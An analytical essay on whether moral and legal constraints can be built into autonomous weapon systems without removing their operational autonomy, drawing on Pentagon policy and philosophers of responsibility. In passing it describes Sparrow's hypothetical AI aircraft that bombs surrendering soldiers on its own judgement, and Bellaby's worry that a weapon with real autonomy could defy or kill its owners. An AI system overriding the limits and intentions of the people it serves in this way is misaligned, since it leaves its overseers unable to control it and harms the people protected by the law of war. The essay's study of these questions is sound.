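# Can value constraints be built into autonomous military decision systems without removing their autonomy?

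## Autonomy, constraints and the dilemma between them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself once a person has switched it on. Navies have used narrow versions for decades, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, and broader ones have now reached the battlefield. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine in 2024, probably the first time that autonomous drones had killed anyone. The Pentagon is working to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on the timetable two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. A growing number of governments and campaign groups want regulation or a ban,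 according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Related systems only rank possible targets or propose a plan, and an officer acts on the result.

The armed forces that want such systems also want them to respect limits. A value constraint is a limit on what a system may do that someone adopts for a moral or legal reason, for instance that it must not attack a hospital, or that human life comes before equipment. One objection holds that a system cannot have both such limits and autonomy, so its designers must choose between them. If the engineers build the limit in, the machine spares the hospital because its designers decided that it should, and it seems to carry out their judgement and not its own. A buyer who wanted a machine that decides would then have a complicated machine that follows orders. If the engineers leave the limit out, the machine decides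 for itself, but nothing stops it from destroying the hospital.

Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, raises the opposite worry to this objection. Saxon fears that as weapons get faster, people will at best be "programmers of the law", a poor substitute for reasoning about the law as events unfold. Both concerns are about human influence through code written in advance, which the objector considers too great and Saxon too small. The word "autonomous" is part of the problem.

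### Two senses of the word

Operational autonomy is the ability of a system, once activated, to choose and carry out actions without further human input. Moral autonomy is the ability, which people have, to set, question and revise one's own ends and principles. Immanuel Kant, who put moral autonomy at the centre of ethics in the 1780s, held that a free person lives under laws of their own making. So even moral autonomy allows constraints, depending on where they come from and whether the agent can revise them. Neither a ship's gun nor a drone can set or revise its own principles. The objection involves both senses of autonomy. The complaint that the machine does not follow "its own" judgement concerns moral autonomy, while the complaint that the buyer has wasted money concerns operational autonomy.

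Lawyers who write about weapons mostly use "autonomy" in the operational sense. Dictionaries define autonomy either as having free will or as being free from outside constraint, and Scherer (2016), in *Who's to Blame (Part 2)*, prefers the second definition for weapons. Scherer divides human influence into direction (setting the parameters of the weapon's operation, from initial design to battlefield orders), monitoring (watching what the weapon does) and control (intervening while it acts). A weapon is more autonomous the freer it is from these kinds of influence.

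A value constraint is a form of direction, so on Scherer's scale each constraint reduces a weapon's autonomy a little, and enough of them remove it entirely. If people fix the target, the timing and the method of attack, the weapon has no more autonomy than a fire-and-forget missile. This gives the objection some support. But autonomy on this scale is a matter of degree, and a rule against attacking hospitals leaves most targets, times and methods open.

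Saxon also distinguishes automatic systems from autonomous ones. An automatic system repeats a fully preprogrammed routine. An autonomous system chooses its behaviour to reach a goal that people have set, so the definition itself includes a human goal.

### The official definition and two existing weapons

Saxon and Scherer both take their wording from the US government. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means attack. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it, as long as it needs no further input to keep attacking.

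The definition has been stable. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in November 2012. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, but it also defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Still, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a debate in which no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

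A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is one that its makers intend to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group but a model of tank does not, so an operator who sends a missile against any tank of a certain model has left the selection to the weapon.

These categories concern what people do after activation. They do not rule out limits set beforehand, and the Department of Defense requires some. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input. Officials thus call a weapon autonomous and limit it in the same document. Their usage does not refute a philosophical objection, but it establishes what an army means when it orders an autonomous weapon.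 The directive covers only weapon systems, so purely advisory software has no place in these categories.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) explain in *Out of the Loop* that people program it with parameters, including speed and altitude, and it then engages the inbound missiles that fit them. The US Navy, in a description that Saxon quotes, says the gun does its own searching, detecting, evaluating, tracking and engaging, and then checks whether it has destroyed the target. It chooses which object to shoot and when, but not what kind of object, and it moves only with the ship. Schmitt and Thurnher class it as an "automatic" defence, whereas Saxon thinks one can arguably call it autonomous.

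The Harpy has more room to choose its targets. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that Israel Aerospace Industries builds to hit radars. Launched from the ground, it flies to the target area, circles for hours and attacks enemy radars that transmit. Saxon observes that the last human decision is to launch it, and no person judges the particular radar. By the Pentagon's test, the crew has named a class of targets and the weapon has selected the individual radar. The manufacturer disputes this. In 2015 it told Saxon that a person is always in the loop when its systems acquire a target, and that current systems have no loitering mode. Saxon contrasts this with the company's own publicity, which advertises the Harpy as detecting, engaging and destroying radars autonomously.

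In both cases people decided in advance what sort of thing the weapon attacks. The two weapons differ in what else they may encounter. Few things besides a missile approach a warship at a missile's speed, while a Harpy searches over ground where people may live, and a radar can stand next to a school. The drones near Bakhmut seem to have had a still wider choice of targets. Their users selected an area and AI identified the targets in it. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", said the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, quoted by Castellanos-Jankiewicz. If that description is accurate, the boundary of the area mostly took the place of moral and legal limits on what the drones attacked.

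### What armed forces want autonomy for

Whether a constraint defeats a system's purpose depends on what that purpose is. One purpose is speed, as in missile defence. Saxon cites a count of at least thirty countries that have supervised autonomous defences against attacks that may leave people too little time to respond. Schmitt and Thurnher expect the same pressure elsewhere, because combat may become too fast for operators, and a force that waits for a person will lose the initiative to one that does not.

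Communications are the next weak point. A remotely piloted aircraft cannot do its job without its satellite link, which an enemy can jam or attack through software. According to an account that Scherer quotes, American drones that lose the link fly in circles or return to base until the connection comes back. An enemy has no incentive to cut the link to a machine that can finish its task alone.

Remote control also requires many people. Schmitt and Thurnher report an estimate that a single Predator drone needs a crew and support staff of fifty-five or more. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, the roboticists Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) envision one soldier doing the work of many, over larger areas and for longer, and a single person deploying a swarm with little effort. They also see a political advantage, since an army that needs fewer soldiers can more easily avoid conscription.

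Another argument for autonomy is the safety of one's own troops. Arkin and Sukhatme point to bomb disposal, where robots have saved many lives. But technicians usually steer those robots from a distance, so the lives saved are evidence for keeping people away from the bomb, which remote control achieves without autonomy. On their account, autonomy could make the work quicker and let one technician run several machines at once.

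The hope of fewer errors is the least settled of the reasons. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that a ban could throw away weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. They presented this as a possibility in 2013, when by their account no fully autonomous weapon had got past the design stage. There has been little experience with such weapons since then. Castellanos-Jankiewicz attributes the deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 to weapons of this kind, but a single incident cannot show whether a human crew would have done better or worse.

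Rivalry between states underlies all of this. Saxon writes that no state wants its enemies to get ahead, and that losers tend to copy the victors. These are all reasons for operational autonomy, and none of them would be served by an air defence battery that reconsidered its principles during a raid.

### The rules that soldiers already follow

Schmitt and Thurnher describe the law of armed conflict as an attempt to balance military necessity against humanity. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined this treaty, but Schmitt and Thurnher hold that most of these rules are also customary law, which binds even states outside the treaty.

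Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. Whether a person may be attacked therefore depends on their conduct and condition as well as on whether they are a soldier or a civilian.

Proportionality applies once a target is found lawful under the principle of distinction. An attack on that target is still illegal if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. A commander has to estimate both before the attack, using the information available then.

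Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take to make the other two rules effective. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must call the attack off. The attacker must also warn civilians where circumstances allow.

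Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when and how its members may use force. They often permit less than the law does. A government might forbid its pilots to fire near a border because it fears a wider war, then lift the order a week later. Not all of these orders are value constraints. An order to save ammunition limits what a soldier may do, but not for a moral or legal reason.

Human soldiers follow all of these rules at once and still make decisions. A lieutenant who may not shell a village still decides whether to go round it, wait for dark or ask for help. Much of what soldiers do is not deliberate. Armies drill them to shoot, move and communicate without thinking, as Saxon describes, because hesitation puts others in danger, but expect them to reason again when the situation changes. Soldiers show that a constrained agent can have operational autonomy. But they also have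 moral autonomy, which a machine does not acquire by obeying the same rules. A soldier understands the rule, can think it wrong, and can refuse an order that is plainly criminal.

### The permitted set

Let *s* be a situation and *A(s)* the set of actions the system could carry out in it. Let *C(s)* be the set of permitted actions, those in *A(s)* that break none of the constraints. If *V(a, s)* measures how well action *a* serves the mission in *s*, the system picks the action in *C(s)* with the highest *V*. Constraints remove actions before the system compares them, rather than adding another weight to *V*, so the system cannot choose a forbidden action however well it would serve the mission.

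An imaginary munition that hunts for radars has two constraints. It must stay inside its assigned area, and it must not strike within 300 metres of an inhabited building. It has found three radars and has five possible actions.

| Action | Value to the mission | Inside the area? | Clear of inhabited buildings? | In *C(s)*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack radar 1, beside an apartment block | 9 | Yes | No | No |
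| Attack radar 2, on an empty hillside | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attack radar 3, beyond the boundary | 7 | No | Yes | No |
| Keep searching | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Return to base | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Without the constraints, the munition attacks radar 1 and perhaps kills the people next door. With them, *A(s)* has five members and *C(s)* has three, and the munition attacks radar 2. It still had to choose, and it did so using facts that nobody knew at launch, since the people who wrote the 300-metre rule did not know where the radars would be. The objector disputes whether this makes the choice the munition's own or whether it still belongs to the people who wrote the rule.

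Small changes in the situation can change how many actions the munition can choose from. If radar 2 stops transmitting and the munition loses it, two actions remain. If fuel then runs so low that further searching would end in a crash among houses, which a third rule forbids, the munition can only return to base. If the route home also crosses forbidden airspace, *C(s)* is empty, and the rules as they stand do not specify what to do. The system still chooses whenever *C(s)* holds more than one action. How often that happens depends on both the rules and the terrain, since a 300-metre rule that excludes few attacks in a desert could exclude every attack in a city.

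The number of actions in *C(s)* is only a rough guide to how much the system decides. A gun that may fire now or a tenth of a second later has two permitted actions but hardly any choice, while a munition with two permitted targets may be deciding which of two crews dies. A good constraint also does not make the set as small as possible. A weapon that never attacks breaks no rule against attacking the wrong thing, but the Department of Defense does not accept that solution. When it asks designers to minimise failures, it means reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while the mission still succeeds, and it excludes lowering the risk by never engaging targets.

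A weapon keeps its operational autonomy even when its permitted set contains only one action. The munition that can only return home computes this on board and turns back without contacting anyone, so it still meets an army's need for a weapon that functions under jamming.

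## Whether a built-in rule puts the human back in the decision

The objector can grant that a munition which turns for home by itself needs no help in flight, and still deny that it decided anything, because the people who wrote its rules had already decided for it. Written out in steps, this half of the dilemma has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A value constraint carries out a decision that people made before the weapon acted.
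2. Wherever the constraint applies, those people decide what the weapon does, and the weapon does not.
3. A weapon is not autonomous if people decide what it does.
4. Armed forces buy autonomous weapons for their autonomy.
5. Therefore a value constraint defeats the purpose of buying the weapon.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, though machine learning makes it a little less clear. If engineers train a system on examples of forbidden targets instead of writing a rule, nobody draws the exact boundary. But people still choose the examples and accept the trained system, so the limit comes from them. Premises 2 and 3 are more doubtful, and premise 4 depends on what armies want the autonomy for.

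### Who answers for the weapon

Philosophers have mostly approached the question of whose decision it is by asking who should be held responsible for the result. Sparrow (2007) argues in *Killer Robots* that an autonomous agent's acts originate in the agent and reflect its own ends, so nobody else is responsible for them. Anyone who holds other people responsible for an act must therefore accept that the agent did not act autonomously. This comes close to premise 3. On this view, if the programmers are responsible for the munition sparing a hospital, the munition did not spare it autonomously.

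Sparrow's own objection is to using such weapons in war. The argument starts from the just war condition that somebody must be responsible for each death, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. In this scenario nothing has malfunctioned, the orders were clear, and the AI acted knowingly and for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

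Sparrow considers whether to blame the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that they could neither predict nor control, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do. Armed forces prefer to blame the commanding officer, as with artillery, where whoever orders the fire accepts the risk of stray shells. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, but not for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. People could blame the machine only if they could punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer in a way that others find morally compelling, which no existing or planned weapon comes close to having.

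Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap. As a weapon becomes more autonomous, it becomes less fair to blame the people who build and use it, and this happens long before the weapon itself could be held responsible. Sparrow compares such a weapon to a child soldier, who makes real decisions that no commander fully controls but is too young to bear full responsibility for them.

The imagined aircraft can form and revise its own values, and no fixed rule about surrender binds it. If its makers had built in such a rule, and the rule held, the aircraft could not have chosen to bomb soldiers it knew to be surrendering. The makers would also have had to answer for the rule. So a constraint narrows the responsibility gap by removing some of the independence that Sparrow thinks creates it. The objector is right that the aircraft loses something. It loses the freedom to reconsider whether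 prisoners are worth keeping alive, a part of moral autonomy that no army has asked for.

Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. If the weapon is a genuine agent, it answers for its own decisions, and it also has rights or at least interests, so sending it to fight might wrong it. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who designed, deployed and used it, as it does when any large organisation causes harm. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, firmly rejects the idea that AI is a genuine agent and describes it as the collective intentions of its programmers in physical form. A blog post, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, compares the software to an office building full of workers who follow the same procedures, and finds no moral difference. An unforeseeable harm may be nobody's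 fault, but the same is true when ordinary equipment fails.

Child soldiers are hard to fit into this either/or, because a child is a genuine agent with rights but is not fully responsible for a killing. Robillard can reply that an agent is responsible in proportion to its autonomy. That accounts for the child, but it also allows the middle ground that the argument was supposed to rule out. A reader's comment under the blog post raises a more practical problem. When a system has learned its behaviour and many people were involved in it, it may be impossible to work out who is to blame, even if in principle somebody is. Robillard accepts that assigning blame is complicated and imprecise, but does not accept that this excuses anyone.

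If Robillard is right that the weapon only carries out its programmers' decisions, premise 2 is true, but it no longer helps the objector. The munition in the earlier example picks the permitted action with the highest value *V*. People wrote *V*, or chose the data from which the system learned it, just as they wrote the constraints. Without the rule about inhabited buildings, the munition attacks the radar beside the apartment block because the *V* people gave it counts destroyed radars and leaves out apartments. That attack is as much a human decision as the rule was. If human origin is enough to make a decision human, then no programmed weapon was ever autonomous, and the constraint takes nothing away. If it is not enough, then the constraint's human origin does not show that the weapon has lost its autonomy.

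Bellaby (2021) reaches a similar point in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* by distinguishing weapons that are "autonomous" from weapons that have "autonomy", a distinction close to the one between operational and moral autonomy. A coded weapon acts without supervision but remains an extension of its operators' will, even when machine learning lets it respond to situations nobody foresaw. Bellaby judges each person's responsibility by whether they had a duty of care, what they knew or should have known, and how far they caused the harm. One person's responsibility does not reduce another's. A diligent programmer bears a little responsibility, the soldier who presses the launch button hardly any, and commanders and policymakers the most.

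A weapon with real autonomy would have to be able to question everything its makers gave it, including the priority of humans over other species and of its own side over the enemy. If it reasoned impartially, it might value an enemy civilian's life as much as that of a citizen of the country that built it, or conclude that killing its owners would do the least harm overall. Bellaby concludes that a weapon that could defy its owners is too unreliable to be useful. This may not follow, since armies rely on soldiers, who can also question their orders. But armies understand what soldiers want and fear much better than they would understand a machine that had rewritten its own principles.

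Bellaby's argument counts against the objection, because a weapon with the freedom that a constraint would remove would be useless to its buyer. Bellaby still opposes weapons with constraints, because officers and politicians would have to answer for killings they did not directly control.

### What a commander controls

Sparrow and Bellaby both hold that a commander does not control what the weapon does after launch. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, thinks this depends on which outcome one has in mind. On Himmelreich's definition, a commander controls an outcome *x* if there is an order such that

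- if the commander gave the order, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
- if the commander did not give it, *x* would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. If the weapon is reliable, whether and when it bombs the compound depends on the order, so the commander controls the bombing. Now suppose the order is to patrol a large region, out of contact, and attack legitimate targets. The weapon finds one and bombs it. In a slightly different situation it would have bombed another target or none, so the commander does not control whether this particular target is bombed. But the commander does control a broader outcome, that the weapon flies and bombs some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and controlling it means controlling a risk.

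Himmelreich answers the objection that the commander is responsible for the bombing itself, and not just for a risk, by arguing that three claims cannot all be true: that the commander does not control the particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that the commander is responsible for that bombing. Other philosophers have rejected the first or the second. Himmelreich rejects the third and holds that the commander is responsible for taking the risk. A killer who starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random does not control which one dies, but is plainly responsible. Responsibility does not require bad intentions. The head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers on a dangerous climb must answer for the decision if a ranger dies, even if it was the right decision.

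The argument's weak point is that the probabilistic outcome is so broad. Every flight ends in "some target or none", so control over that outcome seems to be little more than control over whether to launch. Himmelreich also leaves open how unlikely a particular harm can be and still fall within the risk the commander took, and treats control as only part of what makes someone responsible.

A constraint helps here, although Himmelreich does not discuss it. A working rule against attacking hospitals narrows the outcome that depends on the order. The weapon flies and attacks either something other than a hospital or nothing. In the earlier notation, the order ensures that the weapon's action lies in *C(s)* in any situation *s*, and the weapon selects which action in that set to take. The objector is right that the rule gives people more control, but they control only the set, not the choice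 within it.

Wood (2026) describes how a user can control a weapon that nobody can guide or stop after launch. The user limits its range, its payload, and the time and place of the attack, and sets what its sensors must detect before it strikes. Wood's example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its user can keep it away from farms and building sites, or send it at night, when farmers are at home and enemy tanks are still in the field. A camera could also be added, and all the sensors required to agree before the weapon strikes. On soft ground, where a tank causes little vibration, the user might switch the vibration sensor off. If the weapon still hits a bulldozer, Wood does not take this as proof that nobody was in control, since a soldier who throws a grenade into a building controls the grenade but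 not where each fragment goes.

Many critics of autonomous weapons want more than this. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premise that a machine that applies force without any human control is unacceptable, and they do not want a weapon to go from one attack to the next without a human order. Wood calls requiring human control over each attack a "ban in disguise", which would also forbid existing missile defences. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) take a middle position. They want the required degree of control to vary with the weapon and its surroundings, and accept that milder forms may be enough for some defensive systems.

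Wood's argument assumes that users act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field, since limits that suited it at launch might no longer suit it a week later. The argument therefore doesn't cover Sparrow's aircraft, which learns and revises its values, and Wood doesn't claim that it does. For weapons without that ability, the argument is convincing. Wood also concedes premise 2 outright by denying that machines decide anything. In Wood's view, they carry out processes, and a well-limited weapon extends its user's will. Wood sees no loss in this, since the user wanted the tanks destroyed and did not care whether the weapon had any such desire.

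### General and particular judgements

Applying a rule against attacking hospitals takes two judgements. The first is general, that the weapon must never attack a hospital, and people can make it months before the war and build it in as a constraint. The second is particular, that a given building is a hospital, and it has to be made during the attack. If the weapon is out of contact, no person can make this second judgement. The weapon's sensors and software must make it or, if machines do not strictly decide anything, carry out whatever process takes its place.

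Wood borrows a similar distinction from Sean Welsh, who separates the "policy loop", in which someone makes the targeting rules, from the "firing loop", in which someone or something applies them. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* illustrates it with existing weapons. The Patriot air defence system selects targets by rules that programmers have entered, but a person must press a button before it fires. The Phalanx gun can fire unless a person presses an abort button. A mine explodes without any human decision at the time. People made the policy in all three cases, but their control over the firing differs, and they have none over the mine's. The inference in Premise 2, from human control of the policy to human control of the firing, conflates the two loops.

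People can also make some of the particular judgements in advance. Wood suggests loading a weapon with lists of markings that identify things it must not strike. A list of map coordinates would go further, because someone would already have judged which buildings are hospitals, and the weapon would only have to determine its own position. But such lists go out of date. Last month's list omits a field hospital that opened this morning, while a general rule covers it if the weapon can recognise it. The more of these judgements people make in advance, the less the weapon can respond to what it finds.

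A rule that forbids some actions still leaves the weapon to choose among the permitted ones. Sparrow describes a munition that the US Air Force was developing in the 2000s, which was to search an area of 33 square miles for missile launchers and armoured vehicles and choose among three warhead configurations. A rule against attacking hospitals would still have left the munition to choose both its target and its warhead configuration.

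Some philosophers think that a general rule gives people too little control for this reason. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, whom Wood discusses, hold that people control a system only if it responds to the moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and they doubt that an autonomous weapon can. Wood answers with the example of a man who sets his office thermostat to a cool temperature, forgetting that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to visit. The thermostat cannot respond to the colleague's needs, but the man still controls it, and the failure is his. This shows that control does not require the device to understand moral reasons. The example is less reassuring about weapons, because the owner of a thermostat usually knows who is coming to the office, while the user of a munition may not know who is in the building.

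Saxon's fear that people will become mere "programmers of the law" concerns the particular judgements, which people give up when they only write the rules. The objector's complaint is about the general judgements, which people keep. Both worries can be accurate because they are about different parts of the same attack.

### Which purposes of autonomy survive

Premise 3 is plausible if "autonomous" means morally autonomous, but premise 4 is true only if it means operationally autonomous. To test whether this ambiguity matters, we can take each reason armies want autonomy and ask whether a constrained weapon would still meet that need better than a remotely controlled one. The answer depends on whether the constraint is a rule the weapon can check by itself or a requirement that a person approve each attack.

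| Purpose | Under a rule fixed in advance | Under human approval of each attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Kept, if the weapon can check the rule quickly | Lost where seconds count |
| Working without a link | Kept | Lost |
| Fewer operators | Kept | Partly lost |
| Safety of one's own troops | Kept | Kept |
| Fewer errors | Better for the errors the rule covers | Depends on what the person can see |
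| Sorting data for officers | Kept | Kept, though approval may become a formality |
| Keeping up with rivals | Mostly kept | Lost if rivals do not wait |

Sparrow noticed an "obvious tension" in building autonomous weapons for military reasons and then not letting them use their autonomy. This remark is about requiring human approval, so it does not support the objection to built-in rules. Sparrow expects speed and jamming to make armies abandon human approval, but neither is a reason to abandon a rule stored on board the weapon. A badly chosen rule could still slow a weapon down, for instance by making an air defence gun observe each incoming object for a minute before firing.

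Those who argue most strongly for speed also ask for rules. *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, makes much the same case for speed as Schmitt and Thurnher, but also urges commanders to state in advance which actions they permit and prohibit, within what area and for how long, and when the system must abort. Ukrainian operators already launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam the link within minutes, so success depends on how well they have programmed the software that takes over. These advance instructions let the drones operate without the link.

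The reduction in personnel is harder to judge. CSIS counts three to six people behind a strike by a single small drone in Ukraine: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. Requiring approval would keep only the commander in place, so a drone that flew itself would still free most of the team. But with hundreds of drones in the air, waiting for the commander's approval would limit how fast they could attack. Machines can keep one's own troops out of danger even when people control them, as the remotely steered bomb disposal robots show.

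A rule can prevent the errors its designers foresaw, but it gives no protection when the weapon mistakes a hospital for a barracks. A person might catch that mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues for a legal minimum of human involvement in lethal decisions. It accepts that autonomy is valuable when data is plentiful, time is short or communications links are down, but points out that current AI is most fragile in the same conditions. That fragility is a serious argument against relying on rules alone. However, the paper also observes that operators are most inclined to trust the machine in those conditions, so a person may not be an effective check on it.

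Human approval can become a formality even when a system only advises. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American official said that computer vision had raised the US military's Maven system from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000. An officer still approves the result, so a rule requiring approval does not reduce the system's autonomy. But 1,000 targets a day is one every 86 seconds around the clock. Even if many officers share the work, each has a strong incentive to accept what the screen shows. Roff and Moyes do not count pressing a "fire" button when a computer prompts it as human control if the person has no real awareness of the situation. Wood regards such advice as a greater threat to human judgement than a weapon that nobody supervises. The user of the weapon has to think about targets and bystanders before launch, while the officer receives the machine's recommendation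 first and may defer to it.

Wood's comparison assumes a careful user and a hurried officer, but the user could easily be the hurried one and the officer the careful one. Still, it shows that a person can sign off on each attack without really deciding on it. That is a problem for an objection that treats people as the deciders wherever they are involved.

Rivalry is the only purpose for which a rule has a clear disadvantage. An enemy who knows that a munition will not strike near inhabited buildings can put radars there. In the earlier example, the munition gave up a target worth 9 and attacked one worth 6. But a bomber crew under the same rule would have given up the same target, so the rule makes the army somewhat less effective without reducing the munition's autonomy.

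### Where the argument holds

The objection does succeed against some constraints. If the rules are so detailed that they leave one action in every situation, then people have decided what the weapon will do, and the weapon only has to identify the situation. Such a system may still be worth buying for missile defence, where the hard part is recognising the missile in time. If people also fix the target, the time and the route, they have made the particular judgements as well. A weapon constrained in this way cannot search for a radar whose position was unknown at launch, so an army that bought it for that purpose has wasted its money. The munition that can only return to base is different because its rules left it several options at launch, and later events reduced them to one.

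Rules that list what a weapon may attack are more likely to put the human back in the decision than rules that list what it may not. Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, considers allowing autonomous weapons to attack only easily recognised military targets such as air defences and tracked vehicles. That would meet the most pressing international concerns, but Deveraux thinks it would limit the weapons' usefulness too much, and prefers to forbid certain actions and leave the remaining limits to each mission's planners. The objector's argument does not settle whether to give up some military value or accept a larger risk of mistakes.

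The objection also applies to a rule that requires human approval for every attack. A weapon under such a rule has no operational autonomy in attacking, whatever it can do in flight. It also loses most of its speed advantage and cannot strike without a communications link. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense whom Deveraux quotes, considers direct human control over every part of an engagement impractical in combat. He thinks it is enough for the weapon's actions to follow from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.

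Some rules fall between these extremes and call for a person only sometimes. *The Autonomous Battlefield* gives the example of a commander who lets drones strike armoured vehicles in a certain corridor but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. When the link works, a person judges the particular attack in the cases where a mistake would be worst, and the drones decide the rest. When the link fails, nobody can confirm a target, so the rule becomes a ban on attacks within 500 metres of those buildings. Deveraux sees a similar burden in the Pentagon's rule that a weapon unable to finish within its limits must destroy itself or return to base if it cannot reach a person. How much autonomy such a rule removes depends on how often the weapon meets the condition and how often the link is down when it does. A weapon may rarely need confirmation in open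 country with few buildings, but it may be unable to attack at all in a city under jamming.

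## Turning the priority of human life into a rule

A rule about the 500 metres around a hospital is fairly easy to code because it specifies a place and a distance. The principle that human life comes first specifies neither, so before engineers can code it, somebody has to decide whose lives it covers, whether it applies only to people the weapon kills or also to those it fails to save, and what human life takes priority over. Depending on these decisions, the weapon could be cautious or could never fire.

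### Whose lives, and which deaths

A weapon forbidden to take any life, including an enemy soldier's, could not attack a tank with a crew in it. A milder rule would put lives ahead of all mission goals but let the weapon kill to prevent a greater number of deaths. The weapon could then kill two attackers who were about to kill twenty people, but it could not attack a headquarters just to help win the war. The objector is right that an army would largely defeat its own purpose by giving a lethal weapon either rule. The duty of distinction avoids the problem by letting soldiers attack enemy combatants. A workable rule therefore protects a narrower group, mainly civilians and soldiers who have surrendered or can no longer fight.

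People disagree even about exactly who belongs to this group. Adams (2017) argues that being wounded does not make a soldier a noncombatant, and that the law does not protect the wounded from incidental harm, which is harm caused by an attack on something else. A weapon built on this view would leave wounded soldiers out of its estimate of the incidental harm from striking a gun beside them.

Philosophers also disagree about whether being a soldier is enough to make someone a legitimate target. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, describe the traditional view, that combatants on both sides are legitimate targets, and a revisionist view, that soldiers who fight for a just cause are not. They take no side and use the traditional view for simplicity. A designer has little choice but to use it too, since a weapon that followed the revisionist view would need to be programmed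 with a judgment about which side's cause was just, and every army would judge its own cause to be just.

Some military ethicists hold that an army may put the other side's civilians at greater risk to lower the risk to its own soldiers, a position known as the priority of combatants. Simpson and Müller reject it. Nationality has also mattered in practice. According to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017), the US military ruled out airstrikes expected to kill civilians in Afghanistan, where such deaths would have damaged relations with the government, but allowed such strikes in Iraq and Syria. By the article's estimate, American policy in 2016 tolerated the deaths of 112 Iraqi or Syrian civilians for each American civilian.

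The other choice concerns deaths that the weapon allows. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, quoted in Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction. A weapon cannot always obey both halves. If an air defence system detects something that may be a missile or an airliner, firing may kill the passengers, and holding fire may let a missile kill people on the ground. Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and Unruh defends this distinction in a doctoral thesis, both when outcomes are certain and when they are uncertain. A designer who agrees can give more weight to deaths the weapon causes than to deaths it allows, but must then decide how much more.

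### Four forms of the rule

As before, *V(a)* is the value of action *a* to the mission. Let *K(a)* be the expected number of protected people the weapon kills if it does *a*, and *L(a)* the expected number who die because the weapon does not save them. Let *q(a)* be the probability that *a* kills at least one protected person. The priority of life can take four forms.

| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Permit *a* only if *q(a)* = 0, and choose the best of what remains |
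| Lexical priority | Choose the lowest *K(a)* + *L(a)*, and use *V(a)* only to break ties |
| Weight in a sum | Choose the highest *V(a)* − *wK(a)* − *L(a)* |
| Risk limit | Permit *a* only if *q(a)* ≤ *t*, and choose the best of what remains |

An absolute ban is a risk limit with *t* set to zero, and both reduce the set of permitted actions. Under lexical priority, a lower-ranked value counts only when options tie on the higher one, so only the actions with the fewest expected deaths remain permitted. A weight rules out no actions, because a big enough military gain can outweigh the expected deaths however large *w* is. It is therefore a constraint only in a loose sense. The legal rule of proportionality resembles a weight, though the law sets no value for *w*.

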